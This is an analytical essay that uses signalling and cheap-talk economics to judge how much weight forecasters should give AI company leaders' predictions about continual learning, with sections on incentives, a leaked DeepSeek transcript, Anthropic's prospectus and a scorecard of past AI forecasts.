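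With a bias of 20 points, the boundary drops to 10, and "likely" covers nine-tenths of the range. With a bias of 25 points or more, the executive can't credibly convey anything. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that, under some further assumptions, the listener does better as the two sides' interests get closer.

Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) describes the extreme case, in which every speaker wants the same response whatever the truth, so talk has no content. If job applicants could raise their pay just by claiming to be able, they would all claim it, and employers would pay them all the same. A chief executive who wants investors to be as confident as possible, whatever the truth, is in the same position. But Sobel cites work showing that, under certain conditions, a speaker who can't credibly say how good either of two things is can still credibly say which is better. An executive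 who says memory will arrive before learning on the job may therefore deserve more attention than one who calls both close, provided that the company would gain about equally from either.

The theory fits executives badly in several ways. It assumes the speaker knows the truth exactly, whereas the head of an AI company is also guessing about research that nobody has finished. It assumes one listener with a known interest, whereas a podcast reaches investors, recruits, rivals and regulators at once. Misrepresentation in public also carries some penalty. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, points out that people usually communicate through several channels, some of which penalize misrepresentation. An executive who speaks loosely on a podcast may be careful in a contract with a customer. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* observes that most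 theories either let speakers withhold information but not lie, or are theories of cheap talk, like Sobel and Crawford's. Executives belong in between, because they can exaggerate but face some penalty for it.

### Costly signals

If statements are too easy to make to be trusted, a listener can look at what people spend. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains why employers might pay educated workers more even if education taught nothing useful. In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 unit and others 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Education costs the less productive workers 1 per unit and the more productive ones half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education keeps 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they do better to skip it and take 1. A more productive worker keeps 2 − 0.75 =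 1.25, so they do better to get it. Employers are then right to expect educated workers to be more productive. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

An act is therefore a costly signal of progress on continual learning only if it would cost more for a developer that hadn't made the progress. Heavy spending on research is a weak signal, because a well-funded developer pays the same for chips and staff whether its results are good or bad. A better signal would be a contract that refunds part of a customer's fees unless the developer's agent makes a quarter fewer errors after six months on the job, because only a developer without a working method would expect to pay the refund. None of the remarks tabulated earlier commits the speaker to anything like this.

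Spence limited his theory to people who enter the market too rarely to have reason to build a reputation for honest signalling. He says that signalling costs serve the same purpose for them as reputation does for more prominent people. The heads of AI companies are few and speak constantly, so concern for their reputations ought to keep them honest, but how far it does depends on whether anyone checks their record. Spence's employers also learn from experience, because they hire successive waves of workers and find out how productive each wave was. Forecasters have no comparable series of outcomes for continual learning, because the earliest deadline in the table of claims is the end of 2026.

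### What silence can reveal

Listeners can sometimes learn from what a speaker leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller may withhold the number of apples but may not lie about it. If the label is blank, buyers should assume that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller therefore can't profit by hiding the true number.

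Milgrom reached the same conclusion about a salesman with several pieces of data on his product. The salesman discloses all of it because the buyer suspects that anything withheld is unfavourable. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found that the salesman then reports the most favourable ones. A developer that runs 20 tests of a learning agent and describes three in a blog post is in a similar position. A careful reader assumes that the other 17 went no better than the worst of the three.

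These results hold only if buyers can check the seller's claims, lying is prohibited, and buyers know that the seller has the information. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which buyers can't check because the claim doesn't specify what "best" means. Douglas's "solved in a satisfying way" can't be checked for the same reason. Milgrom adds that the buyer must be able to detect that the salesman is concealing something, and people outside an AI company usually can't.

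Developers also have reasons to hide good news, mainly to keep a method from rivals. Suppose a developer about to release a model with learning weights has a 60 per cent chance of publishing a convincing test beforehand, and a developer with no such release coming has a 10 per cent chance. If neither a test nor an announcement appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.9, and a prior of 20 per cent that a release is coming falls to 10 per cent. If secrecy cuts the 60 per cent to 20, the ratio is 0.8/0.9 and the forecast falls only to 18 per cent. Silence about unreleased research is weak evidence. Silence is stronger evidence when a company already sells a product that it says learns from experience but publishes no measurements, because the product is no longer secret and good figures would help to sell it.

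Competition between companies doesn't necessarily fill the gaps in what they disclose. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that when publishing checkable evidence is costly, one sender's disclosure can lead another to disclose less, and a listener can be worse off with more senders.

### Admissions against interest

A statement that damages the speaker's position can move a forecast much further than a hopeful one. Suppose the chief executive in the worked example has a 2 per cent chance of saying "we are nowhere near solving this" if the release is coming and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. The statement is unlikely in either case, but it is ten times as likely if no release is coming, so it lowers the forecast from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent.

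The forecaster has to check that an admission goes against the speaker's interests. Sutskever runs a young research company, which has more to offer if today's methods fall short, so his complaint that models generalise far worse than people is weaker evidence than the same words from someone whose revenue depends on today's models. An admission also has to tell listeners something new. Amodei accepts that current models lack continual learning, but anyone who uses one can see that. His uncertainty about whether models can do without it is more informative, because his company would benefit if he could say that they can.

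Admissions are also harder to verify than boasts. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove by playing that she meets a certain standard but can't prove that she plays no better, since listeners may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. A developer can likewise demonstrate a model that learns but can't prove that it has nothing better in the laboratory. Its claim to be "nowhere near" would also be cheap talk if it wanted to lull competitors.

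### How interviewers and audiences select

Audiences tend to repeat the boldest of many predictions, so the remarks that reach a forecaster are not a random sample. Milgrom's auction theory describes a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the oil under a piece of land, the winner tends to be the company that overestimated its value most, even if each company's estimate is right on average.

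Selective reporting can greatly reduce a statement's likelihood ratio. Suppose a podcast asks 12 researchers about the coming year, and each independently has a 16 per cent chance of predicting a solution to continual learning if one is coming and a 10 per cent chance if not. A forecaster who picks one researcher in advance and hears that prediction can use the full ratio of 1.6. But most listeners hear only that somebody made it. The chance that at least one of the 12 will do so is 88 per cent if a solution is coming and 72 per cent if not. The ratio therefore falls to 1.2, and a prior of 20 per cent rises to 23 per cent instead of 29. Douglas's prediction probably needs a similar discount, since the No Priors episode included more than a dozen guests and his forecast was the one that spread.

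Interviewers also choose the topic, so how often continual learning came up in 2025 and 2026 is mostly evidence of Patel's influence. Interviewers can improve the evidence too, as Patel did by pressing Amodei about the AI video editor.

### The argument from inside knowledge

One objection to this discounting is that an outsider who second-guesses the heads of AI companies with assumed percentages may be discarding the best information available. These leaders see experiments months before anyone else, and they know which methods have already failed. They also help decide the outcome when the question is about their own company's releases.

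Most of the objection is true, but inside knowledge reaches the listener only if it changes what the insider says. Suppose that internal results look promising 90 per cent of the time if the release is coming and 30 per cent of the time if it isn't, and that the chief executive is always optimistic after promising results. How far that optimism should move a forecast then depends on how often the chief executive is also optimistic after poor results.

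| How often the executive is optimistic after poor results | Chance of optimism if the release is coming | Chance of optimism if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, from a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |
| 60% of the time | 96% | 72% | 1.3 | 25% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |

Access is the same in all three rows. An outsider who reads only published papers might be optimistic 50 per cent of the time if the release is coming and 25 per cent of the time if it is not. That outsider's optimism would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and would move the forecast to 33 per cent. It would be better evidence than the optimism of the chief executive in the middle row, even though the outsider knows less.

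Deference is reasonable to the extent that the forecaster has grounds to think the insider's statements depend on the actual results. A track record would be the most direct grounds. Goldman suggests another that doesn't require the listener to understand the field. If one expert answers every objection and the other can't, the first probably knows more. But he warns that quickness and polish are unreliable signs, because practised debaters and coached witnesses have them too. The same caution applies to chief executives, who get a lot of practice at speaking. Amodei's argument with Patel about programming is useful by this standard, since each man answered the other's point and listeners could follow the reasoning. Amodei's earlier mention of "some evidence" is less useful because it gave listeners nothing to assess.

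The record at Anthropic doesn't support some listeners' suspicion that a decisive internal result lay behind the optimism there. Two months after Douglas's unqualified prediction for 2026, Amodei, who presumably had access to at least as much internal information, gave only "a good chance" within a year or two. He may have been protecting a secret, but the simpler explanation is that both were extrapolating from the general pace of progress and Douglas was bolder.

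A forecaster can also compare a speaker's statements with their earlier ones, which partly corrects for habitual optimism. Amodei gave no date for continual learning in July 2025 but gave one in February 2026. This could mean that Anthropic's results had improved, but it could equally mean that Patel pressed him harder than Kantrowitz had. It would be easier to tell which if Amodei had given details that only an insider would know and outsiders could later check, such as the size of the model in a successful experiment or the month of a planned release, but he gave none.

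## What speakers gain from talking about continual learning

In the worked example, the least certain input was the chance that a chief executive would sound optimistic if no solution were on the way. That chance depends largely on what the speaker has to gain. AI companies need money, but that need gives their leaders different reasons to talk about continual learning. A start-up with a new method needs investors to believe that existing models lack something essential, while a company that sells existing models needs them to believe that the gap is small or will close soon.

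| Motive | Who gains from "missing ingredient" | Who gains from "nearly solved" or "not needed" |
|---|---|---|
| Raising private money | Start-ups with a different method | Developers whose current models already sell |
| Selling shares to the public | Few companies, since it casts doubt on their present products | Companies whose share price assumes years of fast growth |
| Recruiting researchers | Laboratories that offer an open problem | Laboratories that offer a place on the team that finishes the job |
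| Reassuring customers | Sellers to firms that want a model to stay as they tested it | Sellers of agents that are meant to improve with use |
| Influencing regulation | Developers who want to avoid new rules | Developers who want rules for the whole industry soon |
| Guarding secrets | A developer that has a working method | A developer that is behind and wants to hide it |

How much a statement should move a forecaster depends on whether the speaker gains from making it. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to the claim that no AI can hold an ordinary office job for a year without continual learning. The founder of a company built on that claim might make it 98 times in 100 if it is true and 90 times in 100 if it is false, so hearing it from the founder moves the forecaster from 50 to 52 per cent. An executive who sells today's models for office work might concede it 30 times in 100 if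 it is true and 5 times in 100 if it is false, so hearing it from the executive moves the forecaster from 50 to 86 per cent. These figures are invented, but the executive's statement would remain the stronger evidence under most reasonable changes to them.

### Investors and shareholders

Anthropic's need for money is not obvious, because it has a lot of cash but has also promised to spend a great deal. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by 30 June 2026 the company had raised 141.1 billion dollars and still held about 132 billion in cash and short-term investments. (An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.) The Wall Street Journal, which Zvi quotes, puts Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at around 450 billion dollars over seven to ten years. Anthropic must pay 252 billion of that to Google, Amazon and Microsoft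 however much computing it uses.

A company with these bills needs its customers to hand more work to its models. Amodei's position suits that need well, though this doesn't make him wrong. He thinks that models may manage without continual learning and will probably have it soon anyway, so demand grows in either case. The contracts are also a costly signal, since they could ruin a company that didn't expect demand to grow. But we can't tell from them whether Anthropic expects the growth to come from agents that learn on the job or simply from more programming.

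OpenAI is under more pressure. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish news report relaying the American press, says that annualised revenue was about 50 billion dollars in November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below OpenAI's internal target for the quarter. By early December the company had found only 11 of the 20 billion dollars it wanted from investors, and it was telling them that revenue could triple in 2027 to about 105 billion. Investors who think that agents forget most of what they learn at a client's office have good reason to doubt that forecast, so OpenAI has a reason to say that better memory is close.

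OpenAI's staff now have a related incentive to favour short projects. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told employees in a memo that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months, because two years in AI is like an eternity. Memory features such as better notes and longer context are easier to deliver in that time than results from research into learning in the weights. If executives talk mostly about products that are about to come out, they will tend to talk about memory, whatever people at the company think of the harder problem.

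### Researchers, customers and governments

Leaders who are recruiting have a reason to call continual learning important, unsolved and within reach of their own team. Researchers have little reason to join a lab if its problem looks hopeless or if another lab has nearly solved it. Leaders who are hiring are therefore likely to sound more hopeful about their own company's method than about others, and readers can correct for this by giving more weight to what they concede to rivals.

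Talk of continual learning can attract some customers and worry others. Many firms want an agent that picks up their procedures, as the bookkeeper in the invoicing example would. But a bank that spent months checking a model may not want it to behave differently the following week, and a manufacturer may worry that its corrections will improve a competitor's copy. Giving a date is also risky, because a customer who hears that a much better product is a year away may put off buying the current one. A company with strong sales therefore has a reason to be vague, while one with weak sales may prefer customers to wait for its new product instead of signing with a rival.

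If models kept learning after release, regulators could no longer rely on a single test beforehand and would have more to do. A developer who wants light rules can therefore point to what models still can't do, while one who wants rules for everybody gains if officials think powerful systems are near. Anthropic leans towards the second position. By Zvi's account, it will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but holds that any wider slowdown in AI development has to cover the whole industry.

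When developers keep their research secret, one with a working method may sound modest, and one that has found nothing can hint at progress to keep its staff and investors.

A speaker's motives can also change with a new job. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Hassabis resigned from Google in August 2026 to work on drug discovery and on the effects of general AI on society. He may still own Google shares, but he no longer has to recruit for its AI laboratory or defend its research plan. If he now says that "a couple new techniques" are missing, that deserves more weight than when he said it in 2025. A clear difference between his old and new estimates would give a rough idea of how much the job had influenced him.

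### Evidence from earnings forecasts and early announcements

Accounting researchers have studied how such motives affect managers in ordinary companies, whose claims are easier to check. *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (Lang and Lundholm, 2000) compared a small sample of listed companies about to sell new shares with similar companies that were not. Starting about six months before the sale, the issuers published far more about themselves, especially on matters where managers had the most discretion. The increase tended to be largest when existing shareholders were also selling.

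Lang and Lundholm found that share prices rose before a share sale both at companies that had increased their publicity and at those that had kept it steady. When the companies announced the sale, prices fell much further in the first group, which went on doing badly afterwards. They took this as a sign that some of the publicity had been hype. But they found no increase in explicit forward-looking statements, which securities law discourages before an offering. If AI companies behave the same way, a forecaster should expect more demonstrations and customer stories before a share sale, but no more predicted dates than usual.

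Incentives also have more effect when a speaker's claims are hard to check. Rogers and Stocken (2005), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, found that managers' willingness to misrepresent what they knew about earnings varied with how hard it was for the market to judge their forecasts. Investors can compare an earnings forecast with the accounts a few months later, but there is no such test for a prediction that continual learning will be "solved in a satisfying way", so bias is more likely.

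Software companies provide the closest parallel, because they have long announced products that are nowhere near ready, known as vaporware. A late product doesn't prove bad faith, since software projects often run late for honest reasons. To distinguish bad faith from honest delay, Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, worked out when a company would gain from announcing a product too early and compared the result with data from the software industry. They concluded that some firms announced products too early on purpose, to discourage competitors from entering the market. A large developer that calls continual learning nearly solved could similarly discourage people from funding start-ups in the field.

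All three studies concern products or profits that were a few months or years away. They support the view that motives distort public statements, and they help predict when the distortion will be worst. None of them gives a figure for how much a forecaster should discount Amodei's "good chance".

### Companies that need today's models to fall short

In July 2026 Richard Sutton left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). His co-founder, Khurram Javed, is a former student who had also worked at Keen. They eventually want to build an agent that has a trillion weights and keeps learning and planning as it acts, yet needs only 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas", according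 to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The report mentions no investment.

The founders also made their case in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sutton said language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and the pair called synthetic data (training material that computers generate) "a big mistake". Both claims make Oak Lab look more valuable and its larger competitors less so. The interview was much gentler than Patel's with Amodei. The interviewers admired Sutton and told him that one of his essays was the bible of the field, and their firm invests in start-ups.

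Sutton's views came before the company, which followed from them, so he is very probably sincere. He moved to the University of Alberta in 2003, when interest in AI was low, and he explained on the podcast that he had been "doubling down on what I was always thinking". He thinks all learning is continual and finds it strange that the field needs a special term for it. But because he has said the same thing for decades, he would have said it again in 2026 whatever the latest experiments showed, so his statement is good evidence of what he thinks but almost no evidence of what has changed.

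Engram, a start-up founded by Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, depends on a narrower claim. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes Engram's plan to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model knows a company as well as an employee of several years does. The founders see memory and continual learning, rather than raw intelligence, as AI's bottleneck. Their business makes sense only if continual learning matters and the saved notes and longer context that big developers already sell won't provide enough of it. Praise for written memory from either founder would therefore be more credible, because it would go against their business interest.

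Safe Superintelligence belongs to this group only loosely. When Sutskever and two colleagues founded it in 2024, they offered investors and recruits a laboratory with a single goal, safe superintelligence, and protection from short-term commercial pressure. Continual learning was not part of the pitch. The company raised $1 billion that year and, according to press reports, another $2 billion in 2025 at a $32 billion valuation. Sutskever's remarks to Patel about how badly models generalise came after those rounds, so they can't have helped raise that money. They may still help him raise more or hire from larger laboratories.

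### The DeepSeek transcript

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public. In July 2026, a purported 42-page transcript of a meeting he held with investors on 20 May began to circulate in China as a PDF. DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is authentic (Feng 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*).

姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋*, traces the document to an audio file of about 3 hours and 44 minutes that someone transcribed with speech recognition and tidied up with AI. The transcript doesn't separate the speakers, and it carries a warning that names and numbers may be wrong. 姚 searched for the original recording inside and outside China and didn't find it.

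Some evidence also supports the transcript. An institution that invested in DeepSeek told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that the meeting took place in May and that the content is credible (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*). Two days after the meeting, and two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put research on general intelligence ahead of commercial products. This report matches a main theme of the transcript but doesn't confirm the passages on continual learning, which rest on the document itself and the investor's word.

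In those passages Liang describes progress in AI as a staircase. The step for 2025 was models that reason in words before answering, and the step for 2026 is agents. Continual learning comes next, then AI that develops its own successors, then robots. He says that DeepSeek's next generation of model "must" be able to learn continually. The context in 李 and 温's version shows that he is defining "next generation" here, not announcing a release plan. He means that a model without the ability wouldn't deserve the name, and that until DeepSeek has one with it, the company can make its models cheaper, better and faster.

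The investors asked twice when the problem would be solved, and Liang gave no date either time. According to a translation by Momentum Works, which publishes a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, he said the second time that nobody in the world had found a method that really works. He added that DeepSeek had many promising ideas but had made none of them work. Asked how he divided resources between this research and more certain goals, he replied that there was nothing to divide, because the research needs ideas and very few chips. He compared it to a lucky dip. He also said that half of the company's core researchers were labelling data, the slow work of preparing training examples. If DeepSeek had believed it was close to a method, it would probably have moved some of them to this research.

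### Were the investors hearing something more candid?

A closed meeting removes some reasons to exaggerate, because rivals, officials and the public aren't listening. A speaker who expects privacy can also admit weaknesses, and Liang admitted several. He said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the world's biggest even if it spent 50 billion yuan on it, about what it was raising. According to ChinaTalk, he also mentioned that the company could acquire some "noncompliant chips", which an executive would not normally want American officials to read.

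But Liang was speaking to the people whose money he wanted, so his motive to please investors was at its strongest. Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that the round raised about 50 billion yuan and valued the company at around 400 billion yuan (59 billion dollars). Much of what Liang said about continual learning was useful for raising that money. He compared last year's consumer products and this year's business products to sesame seeds and said the watermelons were still to come. An important unsolved problem gives investors a good reason to expect something bigger. If nobody has a method, DeepSeek isn't behind, and if finding one takes ideas more than chips, a company short of chips can still win. So even his most candid-sounding admission, that nobody has a method, is one that someone raising money might choose to make.

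Three details suggest he was sincere. He refused to name a date when the investors all but invited him to, though a date would have been an easy way to raise their hopes. He supplied about 20 billion yuan of the round himself, so his own money was at risk along with theirs. He could also risk being frank because he had a fallback plan, which was for DeepSeek to live on selling access to its existing models if technical progress stopped.

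Speaking in private may have made little difference to what Liang said about continual learning. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, which was meant for publication, a participant is at least as pessimistic, saying that people don't know how to do continual learning, or even whether it can be done. *인재아닌 자원 격차” ‘딥시크’ 창업자 발언 유출에 모금 중단* (윤, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, cites Bloomberg as saying that Liang was upset by coverage of other leaked remarks, about depending on Nvidia's chips and trailing the United States. He then halted a further funding round that was meant to raise 10 billion yuan. So the meeting seems to have been more candid than a public interview, but mainly on topics that could cause trouble with governments.

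Liang's statement is strong evidence about DeepSeek, because he knows what the company has tried. It is weak evidence about other companies. He can't know what Anthropic, OpenAI or Google have working in private, so "nobody in the world" can only mean that he has seen no sign of a solution.

Suppose a forecaster gives DeepSeek a 20 per cent chance of releasing, by the end of 2027, a system that passes the work test set out earlier. Even if the release is coming, Liang might have had no method in May 2026, 19 months before the deadline. If the chance of his admitting this is 40 per cent when a release is coming and 80 per cent when it isn't, his admission lowers the forecast to 11 per cent. Doubts about whether the document is genuine weaken the effect only slightly. Suppose a fake would include the admission 60 per cent of the time, whatever DeepSeek later achieves. The forecast then falls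 to 12 per cent if there is a 10 per cent chance that the passage is fake, and to 13 per cent if there is a 30 per cent chance.

### What changes in a prospectus

Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October 2026. The company's initial public offering in November raised $81 billion, which NTV describes as the largest in history. The S-1 includes the prospectus, which is written for people deciding whether to buy shares.

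Zvi's ten main points from Anthropic's IPO filing don't include continual learning. He sees the business plan's central technical idea as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. It also warns that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

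Recursive self-improvement is easy to confuse with continual learning, but a model that helps engineers train its successor may have learned nothing itself since its release. One of Liang's investors treated the two as the same, telling him that continual learning is called recursive improvement abroad. Anthropic's plan bears on continual learning only indirectly. If AI speeds up research in general, it should speed up research on this problem too.

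A prospectus can be better evidence than a podcast because false statements in a prospectus are easier to sue over. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration document contains a false or misleading statement about something important, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. To avoid liability, its directors and the banks that sell the shares have to show they took reasonable care, so lawyers check each claim. Someone who sued over a remark on a podcast would usually have to prove that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

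US securities law protects forecasts and opinions more than statements of fact, but it protects them less in an initial public offering than afterwards. Congress protected many forecasts by listed companies if they come with suitable warnings, but excluded initial public offerings from that protection. The Supreme Court ruled in the *Omnicare* case of 2015 that an honest opinion in a registration document isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company may still be liable if it omits facts that would change how a reader understands the opinion. If Amodei's "good chance" of solving continual learning by 2028 had appeared in the S-1, Anthropic would have had to consider disclosing any experimental evidence against it.

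These rules encourage caution, so they improve some kinds of sentence and make others nearly worthless. The examples in the table are invented.

| Sentence in a prospectus | Effect of liability | Value to a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| "Our agent updates its weights from each customer's work." | The company must be able to prove it | High |
| "We expect to release such an agent in 2027." | The company must believe it and disclose facts that undermine it | Moderate |
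| "We may fail to develop systems that learn after release." | The warning protects the company | Close to none |
| "Learning systems could transform every industry." | Courts usually find such language too vague to sue over | None |

Filings for share offerings contain many warnings because warnings are easy to add and give companies legal protection. They fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, and CBS News quotes Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, as saying that companies going public commonly list a great many risks. A sentence admitting that Anthropic might never solve continual learning would therefore not be an admission against interest in the earlier sense, because the lawyers would want it there whether or not Anthropic expected to solve the problem. The filing is also meant to help sell shares, and Zvi thinks it plays down the dangers of AI to make Anthropic sound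 as much as possible like a normal company.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the listed risks include Amodei's reputation, which his public statements can affect. If shareholders value his credibility, a badly wrong prediction hurts him more than it did when the company was private. The effect is probably small for continual learning, because his deadline is February 2028 and his wording is loose enough to fit many outcomes.

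The law also affects what executives say outside the prospectus, because regulators could treat publicity before a share sale as an unofficial sales pitch. In 2004 Google had to add its founders' *Playboy* interview to its registration document. Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing under a rule that allows only basic facts about a planned offering. Silence from its executives on continual learning between that announcement and the share sale would therefore be very weak evidence that research was going badly. Amodei gave his dates in February 2026, nine months before the sale.

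OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with Altman's statements. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and had set no listing date by early December. When the prospectus is published, its passages on memory will be worth comparing with his promise of "infinite, perfect memory". A measured description of what ChatGPT retains from one month to the next would be the most useful evidence in it, because OpenAI would be liable if the description were wrong.

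## How accurate AI leaders' earlier forecasts were

None of the forecast dates for continual learning has passed yet, so the only evidence of the speakers' accuracy is their forecasts on other subjects, several of which are now due.

### Twelve forecasts that have come due

The table lists twelve forecasts, made in 2022 or later, about subjects other than continual learning. Each speaker held a senior post at an AI company or was a well-known sceptic, and nobody appears more than twice. Each forecast either had a deadline before December 2026 or said that something would never happen, which events can refute at any time. Many other forecasts would qualify, and anyone choosing among them today knows how they turned out, so these twelve are not a random sample.

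The "kind" column separates a company's own goals, forecasts about a known research problem, and forecasts about AI's effect on work and the wider economy. Four forecasts fit none of these because they are about how capable the best systems will be in general.

| Speaker, role then and date | Forecast | Kind | Deadline | Outcome | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, January 2022 | A model trained on text will "never" learn that an object on a table moves with the table | Research | None | Wrong | Whether a right answer shows understanding |
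| Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Inflection AI, June 2023 | Hallucinations "largely eliminated by 2025" | Research | End of 2025, read generously | Wrong | "Largely" has no figure |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, August 2023 | For an hour or so, "basically like a generally well educated human" | Ability | August 2026 | Probably right | No agreed test |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Ability | End of 2025 | Wrong | AI beat people at some tasks and not others |
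| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, January 2025 | Agents may "materially change the output of companies" | Economy | End of 2025 | Wrong | He said "may" |
| Kevin Weil, chief product officer of OpenAI, January 2025 | ChatGPT "doing things in the real world for you" | Goal | End of 2025 | Right | How well it did them |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Economy | September 2025 | Wrong | Whose code, and which code |
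| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, April 2025 | AI writes "most of the code" for Meta's own AI work | Goal | October 2026 | Not scored | Depends on Meta's internal count |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | xAI releases its model Grok 5 (paraphrase) | Goal | End of 2025 | Wrong | None |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist and critic of language models, 2025 | "No single system will solve more than 4" of a set of hard tasks | Ability | End of 2025 | Right | None |
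| Julian Schrittwieser, researcher at Anthropic, September 2025 | Models work alone for "full days (8 working hours)" | Ability | Mid-2026 | Right | They succeed only half the time |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI has an automated "research intern" | Goal | September 2026 | Right, by OpenAI's own measurements | OpenAI wrote the definition |

LeCun's and Suleyman's forecasts are the most similar to those about continual learning, because each concerned a known weakness of language models. On a podcast in January 2022, LeCun said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however large. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. His prediction about this example was wrong, though he can still argue that the models lack real understanding. Suleyman was too optimistic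 about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI researchers were still publishing explanations of why models produce them in September 2025.

In 2024 Musk expected an AI smarter than any person in 2025, and in September 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that he expected it in 2026. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts, rates the first forecast mostly false but adds that the models' uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Because Musk keeps renewing the forecast, he is about as likely to make it whether or not such an AI is near, so it is weak evidence (a likelihood ratio close to 1). His company's goal for Grok 5 was easier to check, and Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), from a small website, records that the model missed its target date of late 2025.

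Amodei's 2023 forecast has held up better. He told Patel that a model that seems like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation "could happen in two or three years", unless companies or governments slowed development for safety reasons. Nobody has run an agreed test of that length. The nearest evidence is in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. People in their experiment chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to act human, and took the model for the person 73 per cent of the time. Amodei also warned, just as accurately, that such a model might not take over AI research or change how the economy works, because of "mysterious frictions" in fitting a chatbot into a company.

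Schrittwieser's forecast came true on a standard measure, the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours they would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on this measure in early 2026. Because the measure allows a model to fail half the time, a stricter reader could say that the model can't yet work alone for a full day and that the forecast was too early.

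Marcus correctly forecast the limits of AI at the end of 2025. The forecast used tasks from his bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027, such as following the plot of a new film and writing long programs without bugs. Taylor thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but not any four of the tasks. This assessment applies only to 2025 models.

### Ninety per cent of which code?

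In March 2025 an interviewer asked Amodei how AI would affect jobs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, he said AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code in three to six months, and that within a year it "may" be writing nearly all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure. Whether the forecast was accurate depends on whose code he meant and what counted as code, and he didn't specify either.

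| Reading | Share written by AI in autumn 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | About 40%, or 20–25% of code in finished products | False |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | False |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone runs once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Possibly true |
| Code merged by the most automated teams at Anthropic | About 90% | True |

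Merging code means adding it to the shared codebase that other employees use. The figures for all code come from The Information, a technology news site, which asked Claude to grade the forecast by Anthropic, Claude's maker. Claude gave it an F and estimated the shares from industry surveys. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but if the forecast is read as covering all code, it would fail even if the true share were twice as high.

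The other figures come from Greenblatt's post for the research group Redwood Research, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, and rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. He took the forecast to be about Anthropic alone, which he considered charitable, and still concluded that it was probably false. Most people who hear that AI writes 90 per cent of a company's code will think of the merged code, so his reading seems the fairest.

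Amodei has described the result in several ways. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when Benioff asked whether he meant all of its code, he replied "on many teams, you know, not uniformly". Journalists reported the first answer. In February 2026 he told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and called it a very weak criterion. He also said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but it was about eleven, and this error makes the deadline look later than it was.

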